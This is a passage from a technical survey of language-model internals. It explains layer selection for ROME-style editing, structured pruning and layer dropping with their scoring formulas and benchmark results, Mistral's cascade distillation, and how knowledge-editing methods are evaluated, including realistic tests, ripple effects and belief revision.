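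Much of the reasoning behind ROME still holds. Its update formula is ordinary least squares and works at any chosen layer. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing revealed the role of MLPs at the last subject token, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. Tracing averaged over many facts may also help to narrow down the layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing strength with editing success across layers in models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right, and found a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and word positions with stronger traces gave better edits. These are comparisons between layers, so they don't contradict the finding that a trace of one particular fact is a poor guide to editing that fact.

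Testing layers directly is still the safer way to choose where to edit. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma3-12B and found that one fixed layer per model and data set does nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. On the hardest data set for Gemma3-12B, the fixed layer reached 85% accuracy on the edited prompts, compared with 93% for the individually best layers and 68% when causal tracing was used to choose. Because such a search is slow, they also propose a gradient-based estimate that finds good layers without making any edits. *Moir* (2026), a recent editing method, still selects its MEMIT layers by causal tracing, although in its own tests instruction tuning moved the causal-tracing peak in one Qwen3 model from layer 8 to layer 14.

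## How do structured pruning and layer dropping shrink a model?

Structured pruning usually scores each component by its estimated contribution to the model, removes the components with the lowest scores, and then trains the model further to repair some of the damage. *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) introduced the first method of this kind for large language models. Many later methods skip the further training, so the quality of the pruned model depends on how accurate the scores are.

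### Scoring heads and neurons

The most direct score for a component is the rise in the model's loss when the component is missing. Measuring this takes a separate run for every component, and Llama-3-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. LLM-Pruner estimates the change from gradients instead. If $w$ is the list of weights in a component, $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to them and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, a Taylor expansion gives

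$$\mathcal{L}(w)-\mathcal{L}(0)\approx g^\top w-\tfrac12\,w^\top H\,w.$$

Older pruning methods dropped the first term and kept the second, because the gradient is close to zero on data that a model has finished learning. Ma and colleagues make the opposite choice in the simplest version of their score. Their calibration text is not the original training data, so the gradient is not zero, and for $N$ weights $H$ has $N^2$ entries, far too many to compute. The first-order importance of a component is then

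$$I=\sum_k |g_k\,w_k|,$$

where the sum runs over all its weights. A weight contributes a lot if it is large and the loss is sensitive to it.

The order of adding and taking absolute values matters. Suppose two weights have products $g_k w_k$ of 3 and −3. Adding first gives 0, as if removing both weights would do no harm, while the formula above gives 6. When Ma and colleagues cut 20% of LLaMA-7B, adding first within each row or column led to a perplexity of 22.3 and the formula above to 19.1, compared with 12.6 for the full model. The calibration data for these gradients was just ten 128-token passages from a collection of books.

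A newer approach learns which components to keep. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* writes the output of a block as $\sum_k m_k f_k(x)$, where $f_k$ is one attention head or one MLP neuron and $m_k$ is a trainable multiplier. Gradient descent adjusts only the multipliers and leaves the original weights frozen, while a penalty pushes the share of nonzero multipliers towards the size target. The method then deletes the components whose multipliers are zero and merges the remaining multipliers into the weights, so a surviving head can become stronger to make up for a deleted one. Training takes fewer than 30 million tokens, and the smallest reported drop in benchmark performance at 20% sparsity is about 1%.

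### Why coupled rows and columns go together

Removing a neuron means deleting its matching parts of the gate, up and down projections. Suppose an MLP has three neurons, and someone scores each matrix separately and removes one neuron from each. The gate projection might keep neurons 1 and 2, the up projection 1 and 3, and the down projection 2 and 3. The shapes still fit, so the model runs without an error. But neuron 1's gate and up values now multiply neuron 2's column of the down projection, and neuron 2's gate value multiplies neuron 3's up value.

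LLM-Pruner automatically finds the parts of a model that must be removed together. It starts from one neuron and follows its connections. Any neuron that receives input only from that neuron, or sends output only to it, must also be removed. The search continues from each added neuron until it finds no more. LLM-Pruner then gives the whole group one score. For an attention head, the group contains the head's query, key and value weights and its part of the output projection.

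Ma and colleagues also pruned LLaMA-7B without this grouping, using each matrix's own scores and again removing 20%. Perplexity rose to 68,378, which is worse than the 32,000 that uniform guessing over the model's vocabulary would give. Retraining lowered it only to 13,307, while the grouped version went from 19.1 to 17.6.

Narrowing the residual stream involves the largest coupled group. Deleting one of the stream's 4,096 entries removes a row or column from matrices in every layer and from the embedding table, so this method can't spare the first and last layers, which are the most sensitive. At 20% sparsity, it gave a perplexity of 74.6 before retraining, about four times the perplexity from removing heads and neurons.

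### Single weights: Wanda and SparseGPT

Two unstructured methods appear in many experiments on pruned models, although the scattered zeros they produce rarely speed up a model. Both try to preserve each matrix's output on calibration text. Wanda, from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, scores the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ as

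$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2,$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the overall size of input $j$ across the calibration tokens. A weight of 1 on an input of size 10 therefore outranks a weight of 3 on an input of size 1. This matters in language models because a few inputs can be about 100 times larger than the rest. Wanda removes the same share of the lowest-scoring weights from every row and leaves the others unchanged. SparseGPT, from Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, also adjusts the remaining weights. If $H=XX^\top$ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, removing weight $w_m$ from a row causes the squared error $\varepsilon_m$, provided that the rest of the row changes by $\delta_m$:

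$$\varepsilon_m=\frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}},\qquad \delta_m=-\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\,H^{-1}_{:,m}.$$

This $H$ is the same kind of matrix as the $C$ in ROME's formula, and the two stored keys from the ROME example, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, can serve as calibration inputs. For these inputs, a row with weights $(1,1)$ produces the outputs 1 and 2. Wanda scores the first weight 1.41 and the second 1, so it deletes the second. The outputs become 1 and 1, with a squared error of 1. SparseGPT deletes the same weight but raises the other to 1.5, so both outputs are 1.5 and the squared error is 0.5.

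SparseGPT works through a weight matrix from left to right and adjusts only weights in columns it has not reached yet, which lets all rows share the same matrix inverses. It can prune models with 175 billion weights in under 4.5 hours on one GPU. Wanda uses essentially the same score but ignores correlations between inputs, and it can compute the score 300 times as fast. SparseGPT's weight adjustments often bring little benefit. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, both methods averaged 56.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks. The full model averaged 59.7%, and simply deleting the smallest weights gave 51.1%. SparseGPT was about two points better than Wanda under the stricter 2:4 pattern.

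### Why a model can skip a layer

Layer dropping began as a training method. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (Fan, Grave and Joulin, 2019) introduced LayerDrop, which skips layers at random during training. The model learns to work with some layers missing, so users can later extract a shallower model of whatever depth they need. Most current open models were not trained this way, yet many still work after several layers are removed.

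Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, use the residual stream to explain when a layer can be removed. The stream's final state is the sum of the input embedding and every layer's output. Losing one of these many terms would matter little if they were independent, but each layer's output depends on what the earlier layers added. A layer can therefore be removed fairly safely only if it barely changes the stream, so that the next layer receives almost its usual input. This also suggests that early layers are riskier to remove, because the error can spread through more of the layers that follow.

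Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, turn this idea into a score called Block Influence, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between a layer's input and its output:

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell=1-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_{\ell-1}\cdot h_\ell}{\|h_{\ell-1}\|\,\|h_\ell\|}\right].$$

The average is over the tokens of a calibration text, in this case books. The method scores every layer in the full model, then deletes the lowest-scoring layers.

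If a stream has length 10 and a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the new length is $\sqrt{101}$, the cosine is $10/\sqrt{101}\approx0.995$, and the score, one minus the cosine, is about 0.005. If the stream had length 1, the same addition would turn it by 45 degrees, and the score would be $1-1/\sqrt2\approx0.29$. So a layer can look unimportant simply because the stream entering it is already long.

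The stream tends to get longer with depth. Normalisation before each block keeps the block's input at a standard size, so each block adds a vector of about the same length, and these additions accumulate. After $L$ additions of length 1, all at right angles to one another, the stream has length $\sqrt L$. The two cases above correspond to $L=100$ and $L=1$. Men and colleagues prove a similar result only for models with random weights, but they found the same high similarity between input and output in the deep layers of trained models.

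The last layer is an exception. Removing it raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 7.6 to 13.4. Nearly all of this damage came from losing the layer's MLP, since removing only the attention block raised it only to 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the final MLP helps turn the residual stream into token scores.

### What similarity misses

Block Influence compares directions and ignores lengths. Gromov and colleagues use a closely related measure, the angle itself divided by $\pi$. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, a technical report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral AI, use the ratio of the stream's length after a layer to its length before, and keep the layers with the highest ratios. The three scores can disagree:

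| Effect of the layer on the stream | Block Influence | Angle divided by π | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds length 1 at right angles to length 10 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 1.005 |
| Adds length 1 at right angles to length 1 | 0.293 | 0.25 | 1.414 |
| Doubles its length, same direction | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Turns it by 90 degrees, same length | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

A layer that doubles the stream counts as doing nothing under the first two measures, although it halves the relative weight of everything later layers add. Pruning by length ratio would remove the layer in the last row first, even though that layer completely replaces the stream's direction. These cases are extreme. When additions are at right angles to the stream, as in the first two rows, all three scores rise and fall together. But none of them measures whether later layers need what a layer adds, and a small addition can be essential.

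Single-layer scores can also miss changes that build up across layers. Suppose five consecutive layers each add a vector of length 1 to a stream of length 10, all in the same direction, at right angles to the original stream. Each layer has a Block Influence of 0.005 or less, but together they move the stream by 5, and the score for the whole block is 0.106. If the five additions were also at right angles to one another, the individual scores would be nearly the same, but the block's score would be only 0.024.

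Gromov and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring whole blocks of layers. To remove $n$ layers, they measure the angle between the stream as it enters layer $\ell$ and as it enters layer $\ell+n$, for every possible $\ell$. They use only the last token of each passage because it is the only one that can draw on the entire text. They then remove the block with the smallest angle and pass the stream that used to enter it directly to the next remaining layer. In most of the seven models they tested, the best blocks to remove were deep ones that did not include the final layer.

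Dropping layers by Block Influence preserved most of a model's score on multiple-choice tests but severely damaged its ability to write summaries. Men and colleagues removed 9 of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B without any repair, and the model kept 86% of its average score on 13 benchmarks, compared with 73% for LLM-Pruner without retraining. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on XSum, which requires summarizing a news article, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. They suspect that errors accumulate as a model writes. In a compressed, low-precision version of the same model, removing nine layers left MMLU unchanged but raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, and the model ran 19% faster.

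This method seems to damage newer models more. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Block Influence to remove 7 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 6.2 to 63.4, and removing nine layers raised it above 2,000. In OLMo-3-7B, which also has 32 layers, removing seven raised perplexity only from 9.9 to 24.3. Yun and colleagues also found that in Qwen3 models even layers far apart have similar inputs, while in the Llama model the similarity is mostly between neighbours. Their method groups layers with similar inputs, then spreads the removals over the groups. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 27.9 after seven removals.

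### Calibration and search

The alternative to choosing layers by similarity is to remove them and measure the loss directly. There are 3,365,856 ways to choose 7 layers out of 32, and the damage from removing two layers is generally not the sum of the damage from removing each alone, so researchers have developed increasingly elaborate search algorithms. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, April 2026), by an overlapping team, examined whether these are worth the effort. It compared seven algorithms on LLaMA3 8B, LLaMA3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, removing seven or nine layers without retraining. The simplest, one-shot pruning, scores each layer once and removes the least important ones. Greedy search removes one layer at a time and measures again after each step. Others keep several candidate sets or improve them by genetic or Bayesian methods.

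Each algorithm ran with two calibration setups. One chose layers to keep perplexity low on C4, a large sample of web text. The other used common-sense questions and a loss based on how clearly the model favours the right answer. Both used 64 samples. For LLaMA3.1 8B with seven layers removed, the results were:

| Search algorithm | Perplexity, C4 setup | Accuracy, C4 setup | Perplexity, question setup | Accuracy, question setup |
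|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 10.3 | 75.9% | 10.3 | 75.9% |
| One-shot | 21.0 | 59.3% | 166 | 62.5% |
| Greedy | 19.8 | 57.1% | 657 | 61.0% |
| Beam search | 19.8 | 57.1% | 1,370 | 58.6% |
| Genetic | 19.8 | 57.1% | 243 | 59.5% |
| Bayesian | 19.6 | 57.7% | 286 | 57.7% |
| Binary optimisation | 19.7 | 60.3% | 190 | 58.4% |
| Fast block selection | 20.2 | 58.5% | 166 | 62.5% |

Perplexity is averaged over three text collections, and accuracy over six common-sense benchmarks. With the C4 setup, all seven algorithms reached nearly the same perplexity, while changing the setup multiplied it by 8 to 70. The most extreme case was Qwen3 8B with nine layers removed by one-shot pruning, which had a perplexity of 32 with one setup and 54,071 with the other. Calibrating on C4 mostly removed a continuous stretch of middle and late layers, while calibrating on questions removed more scattered layers.

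Kim and colleagues conclude that a layer is redundant only for a particular objective and kind of text. The Llama results for similarity scores, which ignore the objective, fit this conclusion. With seven layers removed from the same model, one-shot pruning by C4 perplexity gave a WikiText-2 perplexity of 14.7, much better than the 63.4 from Block Influence in the tests by Yun and colleagues.

The evidence is weaker for accuracy. Changing the setup shifted average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, and changing the algorithm shifted it by up to 7.5. Part of the perplexity result is also unsurprising, because one setup selected layers for low perplexity and the other did not. The setups differ in both text and loss function, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The algorithms also sometimes selected different layers. Their average overlap (the number of layers two sets share divided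 by the number in at least one of them) was 0.63 for the two Llama models with the C4 setup but only 0.36 for Qwen3. For sets of seven layers, 0.36 means two algorithms typically shared fewer than four. Each experiment used a single random seed.

Still, the results support trying a simple search first. On LLaMA3 8B with the question setup, one-shot pruning reached 58.0% accuracy in about nine minutes. Bayesian search reached 60.9% in 71 minutes, and beam search reached 60.1% in almost four hours.

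### Repairing the model

None of the models in that comparison were retrained after pruning, and good retraining can make the choice of layers less important. Gromov and colleagues tested a crude rule that deletes the deepest layers except the last. Without retraining, it did badly. After brief retraining on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, it nearly matched their similarity method on question answering and text prediction, though mathematical reasoning suffered from any amount of layer removal. They take this as evidence that retraining mainly repairs the mismatch where the two remaining parts of the model meet and adds little new knowledge.

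This kind of repair fits on one GPU because it trains only a small number of new weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin matrices to each large matrix and trains only the thin ones. The result is a low-rank update like ROME's, but found by gradient descent instead of a formula. Gromov and colleagues also store the frozen weights at 4 bits each to save memory. LLM-Pruner uses LoRA with about 50,000 instruction examples, which takes three hours. After a 20% cut using the first-order score, this raised LLaMA-7B's average accuracy from 56.7% to 59.2%, compared with 63.3% for the original model. Perplexity fell quickly during the first 300 steps and then slowly rose, a sign that longer training on such a small data set can overfit.

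Mistral AI's repair is thousands of times larger. The Ministral 3 models, which Liu and colleagues described in January 2026, come in sizes of 14, 8 and 3 billion weights, and all descend from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion. The procedure, called Cascade Distillation, works as follows:

1. Prune Mistral Small 3.1 to 14 billion weights.
2. Train the pruned model to reproduce the original's predictions, on passages of up to 16,384 tokens.
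3. Make two uses of the result. One copy gets further training on passages of up to 262,144 tokens and becomes the finished 14B base model. Another is pruned to 8 billion weights.
4. Repeat the training and branching for the 8B model, and again for the 3B model.

Each pruning stage can remove layers, narrow the residual stream and remove neurons from the MLPs. From the 14B model to the 8B model, the number of layers falls from 40 to 34, the width of the residual stream from 5,120 to 4,096, and the number of neurons per MLP from 16,384 to 14,336. The 3B model has 26 layers, a width of 3,072 and 9,216 neurons per MLP. The length ratio determines which layers stay, and neurons stay if their average absolute value is large.

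Narrowing the stream is the hardest of the three cuts because every layer reads from and writes to it. Liu and colleagues first rotate the stream with principal component analysis, which finds new axes ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and then drop the axes with the least variation. Because the layers share the stream, they must all use the same rotation.

The training in step 2 is distillation. At each position in a text, the smaller model (the student) learns to match the larger model's (the teacher's) probabilities for every possible next token. The loss is

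$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big),$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere. This gives the student more information per token than ordinary training, where the only target is the token that actually came next. Liu and colleagues found that using this loss alone worked better than mixing it with the ordinary one.

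The models trained on between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for the Qwen 3 models, which started from scratch. Their base versions compare with the original as follows:

| Benchmark | Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
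| MathVista, mathematics with images | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

The 14B model nearly matches its 24B parent on MMLU with over 40% fewer weights. As the models shrink, factual recall declines faster than MMLU scores, and mathematics with images declines faster still, although all sizes use the same unpruned image encoder. On MATH, even the 3B model beats the 24B parent. Pruning can't explain this improvement, so the new training must have added ability as well as restoring it. The choice of teacher is one likely reason. In tests with the 3B model, learning from an instruction-trained version of Mistral Small 3.1 gave clearly better mathematics and code than learning from the base version, with almost no difference in factual knowledge. After so much training, the scores are weak evidence of how much ability the pruning itself preserved.

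Liu and colleagues also tried distilling the 14B model from Mistral Medium 3, which is larger and much stronger than Mistral Small 3.1, but the results were consistently worse than with the smaller teacher. Mistral Medium 3 helped only later, when the finished base models were being trained to follow instructions.

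## Does an edited model use its new fact?

On the usual tests, most editing methods install a new answer almost every time. But those tests give the model a lot of help, and most of their questions ask directly for the edited fact. Scores fall by more than half when the model has to answer as it would for a user, and they are also low on questions that depend on the new fact without asking for it. Except where noted, the results below come from single edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model.

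### The same edits under two tests

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called QAEdit from three public question collections (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA). It has 19,249 entries, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with the answer "Horacio Coppola". Many editing benchmarks use false statements as the new facts, but QAEdit is meant for correcting mistakes, so the researchers kept only the questions that each model got wrong before editing. That left 12,715 for Llama-2-7b-chat.

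They scored every edit twice. One score came from the usual test in editing papers. The other followed standard practice for question answering: the prompt includes instructions, the model writes until it stops by itself, and a second language model judges the answer right or wrong. The results for Llama-2-7b-chat, in percent, were:

| Editor | Edited question, usual test | Edited question, realistic test | Rewording, usual test | Rewording, realistic test |
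|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0 | 61.1 | 96.6 | 56.0 |
| ROME (repaired code) | 95.5 | 58.5 | 74.4 | 41.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 79.1 | 45.0 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 90.0 | 32.8 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 87.7 | 12.2 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 38.3 | 8.7 |
| Average | 96.8 | 38.5 | 77.7 | 32.6 |

QAEdit's questions are not the main reason for the drop. Averaged over three models, the older CounterFact benchmark fell from 96.5% to 55.7% when the test changed, and zsRE, a set of simple factual questions, fell from 95.6% to 43.8%. The realistic test also separates editors that looked equally good before. Fine-tuning did best on Llama-2-7b-chat, but on Llama-3-8B ROME reached 69.1% and MEMIT 64.9%, ahead of fine-tuning at 56.0%. (All of these scores are much lower after 1,000 edits to one model.)

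### Why the scores fall

Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the test at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Put in order, their results lead step by step from the usual test to the realistic one. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Prompt includes instructions | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
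| Model writes its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Judge marks the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

The usual test repeats the exact prompt that the editor used. Adding instructions to that prompt lowers most editors' scores by about six points, but it makes GRACE fail, probably because the longer prompt moves the model's activations outside the radius of the stored key.

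Scores fall again when evaluators remove teacher forcing, a training technique in which the model always sees the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. The usual score is the share of the answer's tokens that the model ranks first with this help. Suppose "Horacio Coppola" is four tokens long and the edited model would begin its answer with "Walter". The evaluator marks the first token wrong but then supplies the correct one, "Hor". That makes the other three easy to guess, so the edit scores 75%, although a user would have received the wrong name. The score can be high even without an edit. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) still uses it for zsRE, where Llama 3 gets 35.9% of the target tokens right before any editing.

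Teacher forcing does not inflate scores if an edit counts only when every token is right, because the evaluator then supplies exactly what the model would have written. Park and colleagues use this stricter rule for CounterFact. Partial credit separately inflates scores, and replacing it with a judge lowers them by another five to eleven points for every editor except GRACE, whose score is already near zero.

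Scores for ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning drop most in the last step, which lets the model decide when to stop. The usual test cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, so it misses anything the model would write next. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. Others added false or irrelevant statements. Some of the drop therefore comes from models that recall the fact but don't stop after giving it. ROME's 78.3% with the cutoff is arguably a better estimate of how often the model knows the answer, and its 55.6% without the cutoff of how often its full output is usable. Models have even more trouble stopping when the prompt contains no instructions. In that case, removing the cutoff lowers fine-tuning's score from 100% to 20.2%.

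An edited model can also produce the correct answer through a shortcut. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) compares editing to adversarial attacks, which often find meaningless inputs that force a chosen output. An editing method likewise finds the easiest way to produce the target answer, which may not involve the meaning of the fact. In the paper's example, an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English but fails when the prompt contains a negation.

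### What should follow from one changed fact

Someone who learns that Lionel Messi has moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami will also revise their beliefs about his league and where he lives. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls such consequences ripple effects, defined as all the facts that a model must add, change or delete to be consistent with an edit. The number of these facts varies widely. An edit that places Rome in France would affect the Colosseum's country, the language spoken in Rome and much else, while one that gives a musician a new sibling would affect only a few facts.

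Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests facts within two steps of the edit, using six criteria. One of their examples adds a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, to the musician Prince:

| Criterion | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Nicholas Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
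| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The edits are 2,000 recent true facts and 2,000 invented ones, half of which concern popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues used hand-written rules to generate about 19 to 27 test questions per edit from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They count a question only if the edit worked and the model already knew the other facts involved. For example, a question about the professions of Prince's siblings counts only if the model already knew Carminowe's profession.

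ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66% across the models tested. Logical generalization was much harder for popular subjects than for random ones. ROME on GPT-J scored 5.5% for popular subjects and 53.8% for random ones. In 200 failures after ROME edits, LLaMA gave the old answer only 20.5% of the time. In 45% it avoided answering, with words such as "unknown", and in the rest it produced a wrong object or unrelated text.

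A simple prompt did better than any of the three editors. When Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and stated the new fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average than with ROME. So the model could draw many inferences from a fact in its input that it failed to draw when the fact had been edited into its weights.

More recent editors have barely improved on logical generalization. AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, restricts its update to directions that leave the outputs for a sample of existing keys unchanged. SUIT also removes from each key the components that many subjects share. Park and colleagues tested 100 single edits about popular subjects, with these results in percent:

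| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| Compositionality I | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Compositionality II | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Subject aliasing | 13.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Preservation | 7.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Relation specificity | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

MEMIT's low score for aliases is suspicious, because Cohen and colleagues found scores of at least 86.8% on that criterion in every setting. Many of these MEMIT edits may have failed. But its score for logical generalization agrees with the results in *ChainEdit*, where Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured 18.6% for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 19.2% for fine-tuning and 23.7% for LoRA.

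The design of locate-then-edit methods may partly explain this failure. They attach the new value to the key of one subject, here Prince. A question about Carminowe's siblings has a different subject and so a different key, for which the edit may have almost no effect. There must be other causes too, because fine-tuning and LoRA don't compute such keys and do about equally badly.

### Installing the consequences too

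If a model won't work out the consequences of an edit, the editor can work them out and install them as further edits. ChainEdit does this with logical rules. In one of its examples, the edit makes Carol the father of Alice:

1. A stored rule states that a person's mother is their father's spouse.
2. ChainEdit gives the model the prompt "The spouse of Carol is", and the model answers "Mary".
3. ChainEdit edits two facts together: Alice's father is Carol, and Alice's mother is Mary.

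Dong and colleagues found the rules by searching Wikidata for chains of relations that often connect the same two things as a single relation does. The search produced 3,120 candidate rules. They then asked the language model which ones were generally true and kept about 180.

ChainEdit raised MEMIT's logical generalization on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 18.6% to 58.7%, but the success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. It fell because, in MEMIT's formula, facts about the same subject, such as Alice's father and Alice's mother, have nearly the same key, and one matrix can't map one key to two different values. MEMIT-Merge, a variant that handles such conflicts, raised the success rate to 98.2% and logical generalization to 61.5%.

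Dong and colleagues also checked whether missing knowledge explains the poor results without ChainEdit. When they kept only questions whose intermediate facts the model knew, MEMIT-Merge alone still scored 19.5%, compared with 71.0% with ChainEdit. Stating the intermediate fact in the prompt raised the score without ChainEdit only to 33.1%, so the models usually failed to combine the edited fact with the intermediate facts even when they had both.

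ChainEdit draws the inference in advance and stores the conclusion as another edit, so its gains don't mean that the model has learned to combine facts. Its rules also cover the same relations as the benchmark, such as kinship and nationality, so the scores would probably be lower for consequences that no rule covers. As the rule set grows, the number of edits per changed fact may grow exponentially.

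A newer method chooses the values for the edit and its consequences jointly. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, give the editor two lists for each edit: related facts that should change, and neighbouring facts that should stay. For every fact $i$ that should change, with key $k_i$ and new answer $o_i^*$, the method looks for a value $v_i$ by minimising

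$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i)+\alpha\sum_i(1+d_i)\,\|v_i-Wk_i\|^2+\beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\,\|v_i-v_j\|^2.$$

The first sum is small when the values produce the new answers. The second keeps each change small, especially when $d_i$ is large, meaning the key closely resembles that of a fact that should not change. The third penalises different values for facts with similar keys, where $s_{ij}$ is large, because a single matrix has difficulty mapping similar keys to different values. If the new values still fail to produce the main answer, or fail to produce more than one related answer, the method does not make the edit. On Llama 3, 96.3% of requests passed this check.

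On that model, the method scored 72.1% on logical generalization, compared with 63.1% for the best competitor, and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 58.7%. Its edits succeeded 96.2% of the time, about three points below the best result, partly because refused edits count as failures.

These numbers are not comparable with those from SUIT, because Huang and colleagues made 839 edits in successive batches of ten and also gave every competing editor the related facts. With those facts, MEMIT scored 58.3% on logical generalization, almost the same as with ChainEdit. Most of the improvement over 20% therefore seems to come from supplying the consequences, and the joint optimisation adds a smaller amount. Supplying the consequences requires a reliable list of them. Huang and colleagues checked the lists for 200 of the RippleEdits requests by hand and found that 92.5% had no errors or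 conflicts.

### Which other beliefs should change?

Logic often doesn't settle what belongs on those lists, so somebody has to decide. Suppose an edit makes two people siblings. A rule that siblings have the same father then allows two updates, because either person could take the other's father. Dong and colleagues point out that these updates correspond to different adoptions, which can't both have happened. RippleEdits has a similar problem with Prince. One of its criteria keeps his mother the same, but one of its rules for generating tests would give him Carminowe's mother.

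Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that such cases are common and that the usual definition of editing can't resolve them. Editing is a form of belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without agreeing on a theory. A new fact is usually compatible with many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so it isn't obvious what probability an edited model should give to "Obama's nationality is American".

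Which possibility is most likely depends on background beliefs, so two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A model's background beliefs may also differ from those of the people who write the benchmark. An edit request leaves out information that a person would use. For example, it pairs "The Space Needle is in" with "London" but gives no source, evidence or explanation of how the tower got there. Nobody can list the consequences of an extreme edit, such as one that says the moon is made of cheese.

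This argument does not excuse the failures on RippleEdits, many of which concern consequences that are not in doubt. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, Prince is Carminowe's sibling in every possible world. Hase and colleagues themselves show that edits fail even when the right answer is exact. They trained a small transformer, with 83 million weights, on statements about an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. Where someone studied, for instance, affects their probable occupation. A Bayesian model that counts the same statements gives the correct probability of each occupation after an edit:

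$$P(\text{occupation})=\sum_{\text{school}}P(\text{occupation}\mid\text{school})\,P(\text{school}).$$

Suppose an edit makes a model assign a 95% probability to a woman having attended a particular university. If 60% of that university's graduates are politicians, compared with 10% of people from other schools, the model should then assign a probability of $0.95\times0.6+0.05\times0.1=57.5\%$ to her being a politician.

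Hase and colleagues edited the transformer with rank-one fine-tuning of the down projections. The edited model gave the new answer to every edited prompt. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a question that depended on the edited fact, the model was right only 1% of the time. A larger model might do better, since this one had not learned what "not" means even before the edits.

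Training may never teach a model to revise its beliefs. A model learns to predict text from a fixed collection, so there is little reason to expect a few gradient steps on one sentence to make it rationally update everything related to that sentence. However, models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones during fine-tuning, which is evidence to the contrary.

### Describing the change more fully

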